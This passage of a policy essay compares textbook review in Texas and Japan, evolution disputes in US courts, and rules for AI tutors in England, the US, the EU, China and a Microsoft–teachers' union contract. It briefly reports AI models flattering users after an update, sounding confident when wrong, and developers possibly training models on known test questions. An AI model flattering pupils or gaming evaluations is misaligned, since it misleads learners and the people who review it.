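2. Publishers submit electronic copies and show where they cover each standard.
3. Reviewers with teaching experience or subject knowledge score the quality of the materials. Separate panels of three check them against the board's rules on suitability.
4. Texans have 60 days to comment in writing, and anyone can ask to testify at a hearing.
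5. Publishers respond to criticism, correct mistakes and appeal against low scores.
6. The board votes to approve the materials, reject them or take no action.

School districts then choose their own materials. They don't have to use approved ones, but the state gives them $40 per pupil to spend on those, plus another $20 for materials the state wrote itself, such as its Bluebonnet Learning curriculum. Rejected materials are closer to banned, and in December 2025 the Texas Education Agency (2025) told districts to verify that they weren't using any.

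In November 2026 the board took final action on 398 programs from that year's cycle, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval*. Its fifteen unpaid members can't read that much closely, so reviewers and people who comment do most of the scrutiny.

### Open to challenge, and partisan

Critics of a textbook have an advantage because everyone can look at the same page. In 2015 a ninth-grader near Houston sent his mother, Roni Dean-Burren, a photo of a caption in his geography textbook that described the slave trade as having brought "workers" from Africa to American plantations. She posted about it online, and within days the publisher, McGraw-Hill, promised to rewrite the caption. Nobody could reply that the boy had asked a leading question or got an unusual answer, as they might if the wording had come from an AI tutor.

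Texas also gives the public notice and a record. Under the Texas Education Agency's *State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026), officials post the comments and reports of alleged errors they receive, post publishers' replies within five working days, and keep a recording of the hearing online. Each regional service centre holds a copy of the approved version for the length of the contract. Before a publisher can revise that version, the state must post the proposed change for at least 30 days and the board must approve it.

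The state has to follow this procedure for its own books. In February 2026 the board voted 9–6 to approve about 4,200 corrections and changes to Bluebonnet. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that members had delayed the vote in January for more time to review the problems, which included typos, formatting errors and copyright concerns. Testimony can also affect the board's decisions. In November the board approved two sets of fine arts materials that the state's education commissioner had not recommended, after music teachers spoke in favor of several of the materials, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards* (2026).

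But the party that wins the board gains a lot of power over what counts as an acceptable book. Under the rules, each suitability panel "shall reflect the political affiliation" of the board's members, so a board split 8–7 presumably gets two reviewers from one side and one from the other. Members can also veto quality reviewers from their own districts. Weeks after Dean-Burren's complaint, the board voted 8–7 against having university experts fact-check textbooks. Thomas Ratliff, who proposed the fact-checking, acknowledged his colleagues' fear of "pointy-headed liberals in the ivory tower", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The vote left the same politicians in charge of both facts and values, though his colleagues' worry had some basis, since whoever picks the experts has power too.

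The board's decisions often follow party lines. In 2023, the Republican-controlled board approved five of 12 proposed eighth-grade science textbooks and rejected most of those that covered climate science, as Douglas and Vu (2023) report in *Texas board rejects many science textbooks over climate change messaging*. In June 2026, it voted 9–5 for new social studies standards up to eighth grade and 9–5 for a required reading list that includes Bible stories. Cave (2026), in *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting*, says supporters expected the list to strengthen cultural literacy, while opponents thought it reflected a narrow culture and left teachers less freedom. The board approved the high-school standards around the start of September, and Edison (2026) describes them as an anti-Islamic rewrite in *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas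 social studies*.

Then, in November, Democrats won an 8–7 majority on the board, their first since 1994 (Cave, 2026, *What the SBOE election results mean for Texas educators*). The reading list and the first of the new standards don't reach classrooms until the 2030–31 school year, so the new board could change them before any pupil uses them. Opponents of a textbook decision often have time to organise, win an election and reverse it, but they have no such time when someone edits an AI tutor's prompt overnight.

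### Evolution's "strengths and weaknesses"

In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not require schools that taught evolution to also teach "creation science". Many opponents of evolution then stopped asking schools to teach an alternative and instead asked them to teach pupils to question the theory.

Texas's science standards asked pupils to critique scientific explanations by their "strengths and weaknesses". Critics of evolution relied on this phrase in 2003, when they asked for biology textbooks to include more of the theory's supposed weaknesses. The state board of education adopted the books anyway, by 11 votes to 4. In 2009 an attempt to keep the phrase failed on a 7–7 tie, and the board instead told pupils to examine "all sides of scientific evidence". Don McLeroy, the dentist who chaired the board, argued that somebody had to stand up to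 the experts.

Any scientist would accept the reasoning norm of looking for a theory's strengths and weaknesses, which pupils could also apply to plate tectonics. Scientists objected because campaigners mainly wanted to apply it to evolution, and because biologists had long ago answered most of the proposed weaknesses, such as gaps in the fossil record.

In 2002 the school district in Cobb County, Georgia, explicitly singled out evolution for scrutiny with a sticker in its science textbooks. The sticker read, in part, "Evolution is a theory, not a fact, regarding the origin of living things." It asked pupils to study the material carefully and consider it critically.

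A warning of this kind can change a pupil's mind without giving her any evidence. Suppose she is 95% confident that evolution happened, and assumes that schools are ten times as likely to put a warning on a shaky theory as on a sound one. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the sticker should lower her confidence to about 66%. She has reasoned correctly from a false assumption. The district added the sticker after parents complained, not because the evidence had weakened.

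In *Selman v. Cobb County School District* (2005), a federal judge accepted that the school board sincerely wanted to encourage critical thinking. He still ruled against the sticker because an informed observer would conclude that the board had sided with the religious opponents of evolution who had asked for it. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2006 because the evidence in the record was incomplete. The district then settled and agreed not to use such stickers again.

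In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, went further and required biology classes to hear a statement that Darwin's theory had gaps and was "not a fact", and that pupils should keep an open mind. The statement referred them to *Of Pandas and People*, a book about intelligent design, the idea that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Eleven parents sued. Science teachers refused to read the statement, so administrators read it instead.

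In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John Jones ruled that intelligent design was not science and that the district's policy unconstitutionally promoted religion. Some of the best evidence came from early drafts of *Pandas*, which referred to creation and creationists. After *Edwards*, the book's editors replaced those words with "intelligent design" and "design proponents", and one botched replacement left the word "cdesign proponentsists". Jones called the fallback position, that schools should teach the controversy and not intelligent design itself, "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard". Voters had already replaced all eight board members who were up for election that November, and the new board didn't appeal.

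The Louisiana Science Education Act of 2008 lets teachers use supplementary materials to help pupils critique scientific theories, and requires the state to support critical thinking and "open and objective discussion" when a local school board asks. It lists evolution, the origins of life, global warming and human cloning as example topics. The act mentions no alternative to evolution and states that it doesn't promote any religious doctrine. But its sponsor, Senator Ben Nevers, told a local newspaper that the group behind the idea wanted schools to discuss scientific data related to creationism. Repeated attempts to repeal the act have failed, and no court has struck it down.

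Defenders of these policies have a serious reply. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, opposed Dover's requirement but wants pupils to learn the scientific criticisms of evolution along with the evidence for it. It argues that science advances through criticism, and that pupils who hear only the case for a theory learn to defer to scientists rather than think like them. Defenders also point out, rightly, that a rule isn't bad just because religious people proposed it. Rejecting a rule because of who supports it is the same mistake a language model makes when it rates an argument lower because of the name attached to it.

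The rule should therefore be judged on its merits, by applying it to other theories. A teacher who wants pupils to hear criticisms of evolution should be willing to teach criticisms of germ theory too, with the same standard for what counts as a real weakness. She is then teaching a method, whereas singling out evolution would teach pupils the substantive and false view that it is unusually doubtful. The Texas wording passes this test as written, but most of the people who campaigned for it didn't apply it consistently.

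American courts offer little general protection against selective scepticism. The judges in *Selman* and *Kitzmiller* could intervene because the Constitution forbids governments to establish a religion. A tutor that taught pupils to doubt only vaccine research, or only company-funded studies, would probably not break that rule. Even on religion, the two decisions now carry less weight, because they relied partly on a test of whether a policy seems to endorse religion, which the Supreme Court said in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022) it had abandoned.

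### Parents who object to critical thinking

In 2012 the Republican Party of Texas adopted a platform that opposed teaching "critical thinking skills" and similar programmes. It said their purpose was "challenging the student's fixed beliefs and undermining parental authority". A party spokesman said that including critical thinking in the platform had been a mistake, which the party couldn't correct until its next convention in 2014.

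Three years earlier, Republicans on the state board had defended "strengths and weaknesses" in the name of critical thinking. Different people were involved, and the two positions are compatible, so the contrast doesn't show hypocrisy. A parent can want her child to question what scientists say and to accept what his family believes. She disagrees with the school about which beliefs pupils should examine, and praising critical thinking doesn't settle that.

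The parents in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987) made a similar objection in court. Their Tennessee school district had adopted a reading series in 1983 with stories from many cultures and religions. Vicki Frost and other fundamentalist Christian parents objected to passages about evolution, magic and telepathy, among other things. They complained that the books repeatedly exposed their children to other outlooks without indicating which was right. They didn't claim that the school made the children agree with any of it. Frost testified that she didn't want her children to make critical judgments in areas where the Bible gives the answer.

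A trial judge ruled that the children could leave the reading lessons and learn to read at home. The federal appeals court reversed, holding that exposing a student to an idea doesn't burden her religion unless the school also requires her to affirm or deny the idea. One of the judges added that, even if there was a burden, teaching children to read critically was important enough to justify it.

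*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) moved the law in parents' favour. In 2022 schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to elementary school reading lessons. The schools let parents withdraw their children at first, but stopped allowing this in 2023. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the schools had to notify them in advance and let them opt their children out while the case continued. The majority thought the lessons did more than expose children to ideas. It cited guidance suggesting that teachers "disrupt" pupils' "either/or thinking" about gender. Critical thinking courses commonly teach students to spot a false choice between two options, but the guidance used this skill to support one side of a moral dispute, much as the Cobb County sticker used open-mindedness. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned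 that schools could not realistically give notice of every lesson that might conflict with some family's religion.

Giving notice would be even harder with an AI tutor. A teacher knows that she will read a storybook on Thursday, but a tutor discusses gender or evolution whenever a pupil asks. A school could tell parents which topics the tutor will discuss and how, and let them block some topics. It could also let parents refuse the tutor altogether, a choice they have under the Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026). The act requires that pupils who opt out still get the core lessons and face no academic penalty.

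Parents can't avoid a reasoning norm by blocking a topic. "Compare several sources" comes up in history, science and the water story, so a parent who objects to it would have to take her child off the tutor entirely. Presenting more viewpoints can't satisfy everyone either, because a parent like Frost would have objected to a tutor that made the best case for every side.

### Ienaga and Japan's textbook screening

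In Japan, officials at the national education ministry screen every textbook before schools can use it. A council that the ministry appoints advises them, and there is no elected board that voters could remove.

In the 1960s Japan's education ministry rejected a high-school history textbook by the historian Saburō Ienaga, then demanded hundreds of changes. He sued in 1965, 1967, and 1984. In 1970 a Tokyo court ruled that officials had gone too far by judging the content of his scholarship, but higher courts later upheld the textbook screening system. In August 1997 the Supreme Court decided his last case. It again found the system constitutional but ruled that the ministry had acted unlawfully in making him delete a passage about Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in biological experiments. He received ¥400,000, or about $3,400, for this and three other points that a lower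 court had already decided in his favor.

The ministry said in 1983 that there was too little reliable research for a textbook to mention the subject. It did not claim that the passage was false. This is a reasoning norm about how much proof a claim needs, and officials used it to keep a war crime out of classrooms. The judges could check the ministry's claim against the research available in 1983 because officials had given a specific reason for a specific deletion.

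Since 2014 the ministry has required textbooks to say when historians have no generally accepted figure, such as a death toll, for an event in modern history. This seems like good calibration, and pupils might well benefit if publishers did it for every uncertain number. But the same rules require textbooks to reflect the government's official position wherever it has one, so pupils learn to be cautious about historians' estimates and to accept the cabinet's view.

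A ministry could put both rules into a tutor's system prompt in two sentences, and it might face less opposition than it did over textbooks. Ienaga knew what officials had made him remove, cared about it and could sue. A tutor's answers have no such author. The operator's staff would know about the instruction, but they would probably want to keep the contract.

### Textbook-style review of AI so far

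South Korea has come closest to reviewing AI the way other countries review textbooks. In 2024 companies submitted 146 AI digital textbooks for government certification. The Asia Business Daily's *On the Brink of Losing Billions Due to Opaque Evaluation Criteria* reports that reviewers considered curriculum content, data security, compatibility with school devices and whether pupils could easily use the AI functions. The review took three months, compared with eight for printed books. Companies that failed the first round complained that they didn't know what to appeal because the ministry had not told them why they failed, whereas in Texas they could have read the reviewers' scores.

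The 76 textbooks that passed were for subjects such as maths and English. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Exclude Korean and Practical Arts* reports that the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, delayed the social studies and science textbooks for elementary and middle schools by a year because they needed more inspection. The review never reached those subjects. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that parliament removed the products' status as textbooks after one semester, when about 30% of schools were using them, and that the ministry said it would suspend its review process. Schools may still use the products as ordinary teaching materials, which don't need certification. Lee had warned that this would leave nobody checking the quality of their content.

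Texas has approved at least one AI tutor. Carnegie Learning (2025) announced in December that a package including MATHia, its maths tutor, had passed the state's review. MATHia grew out of 1990s software that takes pupils through maths problems, so its approval is little guide to how Texas would handle a tutor that can discuss anything. The state's rule on updates covers online products "for which all users receive the same updates". An operator could send every pupil the same update to a language model without knowing what the model would tell each of them. The board already has many updates to conventional products to consider. In June 2026 a single agenda item, the Texas State Board of Education's *Approval of Updates and Substitutions to Approved Instructional Materials* (2026), covered changes from 12 publishers, including Carnegie Learning.

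Other states have passed or proposed weaker checks. Oklahoma's act requires an educator to review AI outputs "prior to use in instruction". A teacher can review a worksheet in advance, but a tutor that had to wait for her approval before each reply couldn't hold a conversation. Schools will probably interpret the rule loosely or not use live tutors. Maryland's original bill would have had a university evaluate AI tools and certify them each year. In the amended text of the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026), the state Senate replaced this with a scoring guide that school systems must use when they choose tools themselves. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill as enacted, though its summary of the bill still mentions certification.

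The *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a template for state laws from the American education group ExcelinEd, would have states publish a list of AI tools they have reviewed for privacy, accessibility and fit with the curriculum. Its section on educational efficacy is intentionally blank.

No state or district appears to have put a language-model tutor through a textbook-style review of what it tells pupils. For *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews American curricula, examined public information from ten companies and looked for existing evaluations of their AI features. It found several that covered privacy, safety and bias, but no review of teaching quality comparable to those for core textbooks. Tutoring products were among the least likely to go through a standard adoption process, partly because many families get them directly. The scan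 was small, and EdReports didn't test any products itself.

### What could replace the fixed text

Texas could let its elected board vote on AI tutors, but it would be harder to give the board, and the parents who testify to it, something definite to examine.

| What textbook review relies on | Problem with a tutor | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Every pupil has the same text | Every conversation is different | A frozen version of the model, prompt, library and settings |
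| Anyone can read it before the vote | The conversations haven't happened yet | Published transcripts of trial lessons |
| Reviewers check it against standards | Nobody can check every possible answer | A standing set of test questions |
| The board approves each change | A small edit can affect thousands of answers | New tests after every update, and a new vote if the answers shift |

The operator would promise not to change the tutor during the school year, and the developer would have to keep the same model available. The tutor's answers would still vary, but people could investigate complaints. If a father reported that the tutor had called evolution "just a theory", reviewers could run his daughter's conversation a hundred times on the same version and count how often the tutor said this. If the tutor could change mid-year, the operator could reply to any complaint that it had since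 updated the tutor.

Freezing a tutor also preserves its mistakes. If Texas applied its 30-day posting rule to tutors, people might catch a bad update, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, before it reached any pupil. But an urgent correction would also have to wait a month. A sensible exception would let operators immediately return to an earlier version the board had approved, or switch off a faulty feature.

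Testers could pose as pupils of different ages and opinions, and the state could publish a random selection of the transcripts before the hearing. The selection has to be random because an operator would choose its best conversations. Using testers keeps real pupils' conversations private.

Transcripts would show parents how the tutor usually behaves but could easily miss rare problems. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no example of a fault, reviewers can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of conversations. In a state where pupils had a million conversations, that could still mean nearly 10,000 faulty ones. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 transcripts without the fault, which is more than most parents would read.

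A program could put a standing set of questions to every tutor and compare the answers with a scoring guide. The evolution disputes suggest asking, in identical words, for the weaknesses of evolution, germ theory and plate tectonics, then checking whether the tutor is equally ready to explain how scientists have answered the criticisms of each theory.

Some questions would have to stay secret, because developers might train their models to do well on any they had seen. But parents can't object to a question they haven't read. Exam boards have a similar problem and usually publish their papers after the exam. A state could also publish its questions after using them and write new ones each year.

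The political fight would then move to the test set, just as Texans fought over a phrase in the standards as well as over particular books. A board that disliked evolution could mark tutors down for failing to mention the theory's weaknesses. The law could make this harder by requiring every question about reasoning to appear in matching versions on several subjects. A board that wanted more doubt about evolution would then have to ask for as much doubt about germ theory and defend that to parents and doctors. University experts could write the factual answers while the board decided which public values to include. Texas came within one vote of trying this division of labour for textbooks.

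**Review after updates.** The state could rerun the tests whenever a developer or operator changed anything. Suppose the approved tutor tells pupils to check an official source first in 60% of 1,000 test conversations, and an updated version does so in 75%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the tutor's behavior has almost certainly changed. The board might require a new hearing and vote for any shift of more than ten points, and let operators make smaller changes after posting the results.

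Each new version should be compared with the one the board approved, not just the one before it. Otherwise an operator could take the tutor from 60% to 96% in four changes of nine points each without triggering a vote.

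## Government rules for AI in schools

England, the United States, the European Union and China all have rules that affect AI tutors, but none requires repeated tests of how a tutor teaches pupils to reason. Most of the rules concern pupils' data, harmful content or politics. England's rules address reasoning the most, and they look like ordinary advice on teaching.

### England's product safety standards

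The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out the features that AI products should have before English schools and colleges use them. The department published these standards in January 2025 and a year later added four sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. In several of the new rules, the government sets reasoning norms.

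Under the rules on cognitive development, a tutor shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should ask the pupil to try a step or explain what she already understands, then offer a hint, then more detail, and show the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". If she tries to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely, such as a writing aid, the product should slow her down or ask a teacher to approve. It should also tell teachers how often pupils rely on it to think for them, for example by pasting text into an answer box.

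The English rules set a norm that students should try before asking. OpenAI's study mode teaches much the same norm, but a student can switch it off mid-conversation. The rules make this approach the default and harder to leave.

Withholding answers until a pupil has made a genuine attempt suits exercises, but a pupil who asks whether her tap water contains lead may need to know the test results straight away. The department allows exceptions only in "specific cases, such as the review of prior knowledge". It doesn't distinguish between problems a teacher has set and questions a pupil asks because she wants the answer, so suppliers will have to make that distinction themselves.

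The rules on manipulation cover products for teachers as well as pupils. They ban flattery, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", and pressure to conform, such as telling a pupil that her classmates have already finished. Flattery matters for reasoning because a pupil can learn from praise only if the tutor praises good ideas more often than bad ones.

The same list rules out "absolute, or unjustified confidence". This calibration norm is probably the most valuable rule in the document, since the leading models in Arronte Alvarez and Fincham's tutoring study were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The department doesn't say how well calibrated a tutor has to be. If 60 out of 400 answers that a tutor phrased as certain were wrong, it would be right only 85% of the time when it sounded certain, and somebody would have to decide whether that was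 good enough. On questions with no answer key, people will disagree about which confidence is justified. For example, the Amnesty member who taught that the death penalty was wrong thought her confidence was justified, but others could disagree.

One of the new rules makes it slightly harder for AI products to express uncertainty accurately. To stop pupils from treating a product as a person, the department asks suppliers to avoid phrases such as "I think", which OpenAI's Model Spec recommends for expressing uncertainty. A supplier that builds on OpenAI's models therefore has to find another way to express doubt, and some of the obvious substitutes are worse. For example, "the evidence suggests" is impersonal, but it implies that there is evidence when there may be none.

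The standards carry no penalties of their own. They set out what the department says products "should" do or what it "expects", and schools may use them when deciding what to buy. The department accepts that only companies further up the supply chain can meet some of the standards, but it makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for them. A small company that sells a tutor built on another company's model is therefore responsible for behaviour that the other company trained into the model.

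### The missing duty of balance

The standards do not call for AI tutors to treat political questions fairly. The department refers suppliers and schools to laws on data protection, copyright, equality and computer misuse, but not to the Education Act 1996. A tutor could give patient hints, avoid flattery and flag uncertainty while sending pupils only to sources from one side.

The Education Act's duties on schools fill part of this gap, since a head who assigned a slanted tutor to a class couldn't simply blame the supplier. But a school can't inspect how a developer graded its model's answers. The duties also cover only political issues and partisan views, so they don't cover a reasoning norm like "start with the official source", even though it can determine what a pupil believes about many political issues. They also don't apply when a pupil uses her own ChatGPT account at home.

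The department already expects products to record what pupils type and what the tutor replies, but the reports it wants teachers to receive cover harmful content, emotional engagement, hours of use and pupils handing their thinking over to the tutor. It could close much of the gap with a short addition asking suppliers to give schools the results of paired tests on political questions, along with a sample of conversations about them. The expectation of balance that schools face would then also apply to suppliers, who can change the tutor's instructions when schools often can't.

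### The American order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has a rule about political neutrality in AI, but it hardly reaches schools. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) on 23 July 2025. The order opens with the role of AI in "how Americans of all ages learn new skills", but it governs only the AI that federal agencies buy. It also advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports.

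Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool whose developer doesn't intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers.

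Truth-seeking includes a reasoning norm much like the English one on confidence. The neutrality principle covers only intentional slant, so it would not cover an accident like Grok's old instructions in July 2025. It also allows partisan judgements that the user has asked for or that are "readily accessible" to her. A company could therefore arguably sell an agency an openly conservative or progressive model, as long as its users could see the slant.

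The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, explained how to apply the order in a December 2025 memo known as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- the model's acceptable use policy
- summary documents about the model, the system or its training data
- guides for users
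- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Federal agencies may ask vendors for more if they think a particular use calls for it. They can request the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts, and an account of any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. They can also ask what instructions the system prompt contains for cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Schools could usefully ask the same question, since it directly concerns reasoning norms.

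Vought, the office's director, also told agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, as are models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should still check those models. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

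The memo binds federal agencies, not school districts. The main exception is presumably the schools that the federal government runs, such as the Defense Department's schools for the children of service members. The order could also affect other pupils indirectly if a developer retrained its main model to win federal contracts, because every tutor built on that model would change too. But a developer could probably satisfy an agency more cheaply by writing a separate system prompt for it, which would leave school products unchanged.

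The policy has been criticized for opposite reasons. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute in New York, argued that the order would promote censorship because companies would have to match an agency's definition of truth-seeking and neutrality or lose its business. Hickok (2026) thinks the memo is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Both could be right, since a vague standard with little testing lets officials punish a company they dislike and gives everyone else little assurance that the models are neutral.

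### Tutoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The list is in the Act's third annex, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. For education it covers systems intended to:

- decide who gets into a school or course, or assign people to one
- evaluate what students have learned, including when the result is used to steer their learning
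- assess what level of education someone should receive
- detect cheating and other banned behaviour during tests

Explaining a subject isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A tutor that only discussed the water story with a pupil would probably not be high-risk, regardless of how it taught her to weigh the agency's word. If it also marked her answer and used the mark to choose her next lesson, it probably would be. Developers can claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, but many adaptive tutors build a profile of each pupil, and ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that listed systems that profile people never qualify.

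Systems labelled high-risk must meet requirements for risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Developers must also examine their training data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to discrimination. The listed concerns don't include political slant or the standard of proof that a tutor teaches. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A tutor that made a class slightly more favourable to nuclear power would probably not fall under this ban.

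The EU has a constitutional reason not to regulate the content of teaching, which its treaties leave to member states. The European Commission has revised its advice to teachers on AI, but the advice is non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

The high-risk rules for education don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments that the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay was that standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards on how companies can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, lists one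 such standard as published, on quality management. In May 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for what counts as high-risk.

### A European treaty on AI in education?

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU and has more ambitious plans for schools. In a paper arguing for a binding legal instrument, it describes the educational use of AI as "largely unregulated" and points out that pupils in compulsory schooling can't meaningfully opt out. Their inability to opt out is a better argument for special rules than any general worry about AI.

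That instrument doesn't exist yet. According to RGSL, a law school in Riga, one of its professors will be the principal drafter for an expert group appointed by member states. The group is also working on a European framework for evaluating educational technology, which could matter more than the instrument to a school choosing an AI tutor.

Governments have so far agreed on a recommendation on AI and education, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 4 September. It gives weight to pupils' autonomy and makes seven practical recommendations on matters such as curricula, assessment and teacher training. Eunews reports that it implements an article of the organisation's AI treaty that commits states to promoting digital literacy. Such recommendations don't bind governments or developers, but they could help pupils to question an AI tutor, which no product standard can do for them.

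### Core socialist values

China's government regulates what models may say much more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must uphold the "core socialist values" and prevent content that, for example, incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. They must also take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable.

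China's core values are twelve words or phrases, including democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. Few parents anywhere would object to most of them, but their effect depends on how the ruling party interprets them.

A technical standard from February 2024 makes the rule testable. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system and history, so to pass, the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably rather than avoid politics altogether.

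Unlike the English, American and European rules, China's standard sets a pass mark for a model's answers. It shows that a government can audit models' behaviour on a large scale, and that the fairness of an audit depends on its question bank. A pupil whose tutor passes may also learn the reasoning norm that an official account settles a question. The politics textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues studied raised students' trust in officials, and a tutor could plausibly do the same.

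### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

In the United States, Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a trade union, announced a contract on 9 September 2026 that they presented as a response to the lack of meaningful federal and state rules (Microsoft, 2026). Its terms are in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The AFT launched the academy in 2025 to train teachers, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the same companies that the academy holds to the standard.

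Most of the 31 pages concern data. Microsoft may not use pupils' or teachers' data to train its models, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security, and it must report breaches within 72 hours. A few terms affect what pupils learn from a tutor:

- Microsoft may not intentionally run a system that generates content it knows is "materially false or misleading".
- It may not offer pupils features that simulate friendship or keep them engaged for longer than the task requires.
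- Its products must warn pupils, in language suited to their age, that answers may be wrong.
- It must publish a plain-language account of how its products generate answers, what data trained the models and how they tend to fail.

The standard does not address political balance or how a tutor should weigh evidence. One clause might cover a change in reasoning norms, because schools must be told about new features that involve "material changes to how the AI operates". A school could argue that this includes an update that made the tutor give official sources more weight, but Microsoft could answer that it had added no feature.

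The terms also cover less than the announcement suggests. They exclude general-purpose products that Microsoft didn't design mainly for education, even when schools use them. Microsoft can withdraw with 60 days' notice. Microsoft offers the protections to every American school district from 1 November 2026, according to its fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, but a district has to add them to its own agreement. A district that does so can end the contract or seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms.

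On 2 December Microsoft followed up with a guide for parents that explains its school products and teachers' controls over them. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that by then about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest in the contract terms. Anthropic had also adopted the standard. Gioino (2026) reports in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness".

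Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that doesn't address how AI affects children's learning and well-being. The advocacy group Fairplay applauded the union's leaders, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach*. The union doesn't regard the contract as a substitute for legislation and still wants federal and state legal standards, according to Sparks (2026) in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. Clancy is right that the terms barely address learning, but a ban on using pupils' data is worth having, and a district can enforce it in court.

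Large districts have more direct power. In September New York City suspended pupils' use of AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year, and Los Angeles announced broad restrictions for all ages. Keierleber reports that Google then told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Thirty-nine Democrats in Congress asked federal regulators to investigate. A school's right to switch off a feature is much less useful if the developer can respond by withdrawing another service.

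### One bad rule under six regimes

Suppose an AI tutor in a public school teaches pupils all year that a product, such as a weedkiller, is safe whenever a study has found no harm, and never mentions how small the studies were.

| Rules | Would they stop this tutor? |
|---|---|
| England's standards and Education Act | Possibly. The tutor shows unjustified confidence, but the standards carry no penalty, and the Act applies only when the subject is political |
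| US order and memo | No, because a school district isn't a federal agency |
| EU AI Act | Probably not. From December 2027, a tutor that also marks pupils will need documentation and human oversight |
| Council of Europe recommendation | No. It guides governments and doesn't bind developers |
| China's measures | Possibly, under the duty to improve accuracy, though officials test mainly for political content |
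| Microsoft's agreement | Only if the district had adopted it and Microsoft knew that the advice was materially misleading |

Only England's standards come close to naming the fault. A regulator could name it directly, for example by expecting AI tutors to tell pupils whether a study was large enough to detect the harm in question. But more precise rules also give the government more control over how pupils reason.

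### When the government defines neutrality

Many people who dislike the idea of OpenAI or xAI shaping how children think would like a government to do it even less. Their case against a legal duty of neutrality runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule against imposing views needs an official test of what counts as imposing one.
2. Whoever writes the test can write it so that their own views pass as neutral.
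3. A developer can slant only its own models, but a government can apply its test to every tutor in the country.
4. So a rule meant to protect pupils from developers' opinions could leave them with fewer points of view than they had before.

The executive order is good evidence for the second step. It requires ideological neutrality, yet its opening section calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. An agency guided by this passage could mark down a model for fairly presenting the case for affirmative action. Japan's textbook rules similarly required caution about historians' estimates and deference to the cabinet's position. Reasoning norms make this easier because an official who decides what counts as "reliable information" doesn't need to dictate conclusions.

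Suppliers may also play safe by having their tutors avoid politics, as some American broadcasters said they had done under the Fairness Doctrine.

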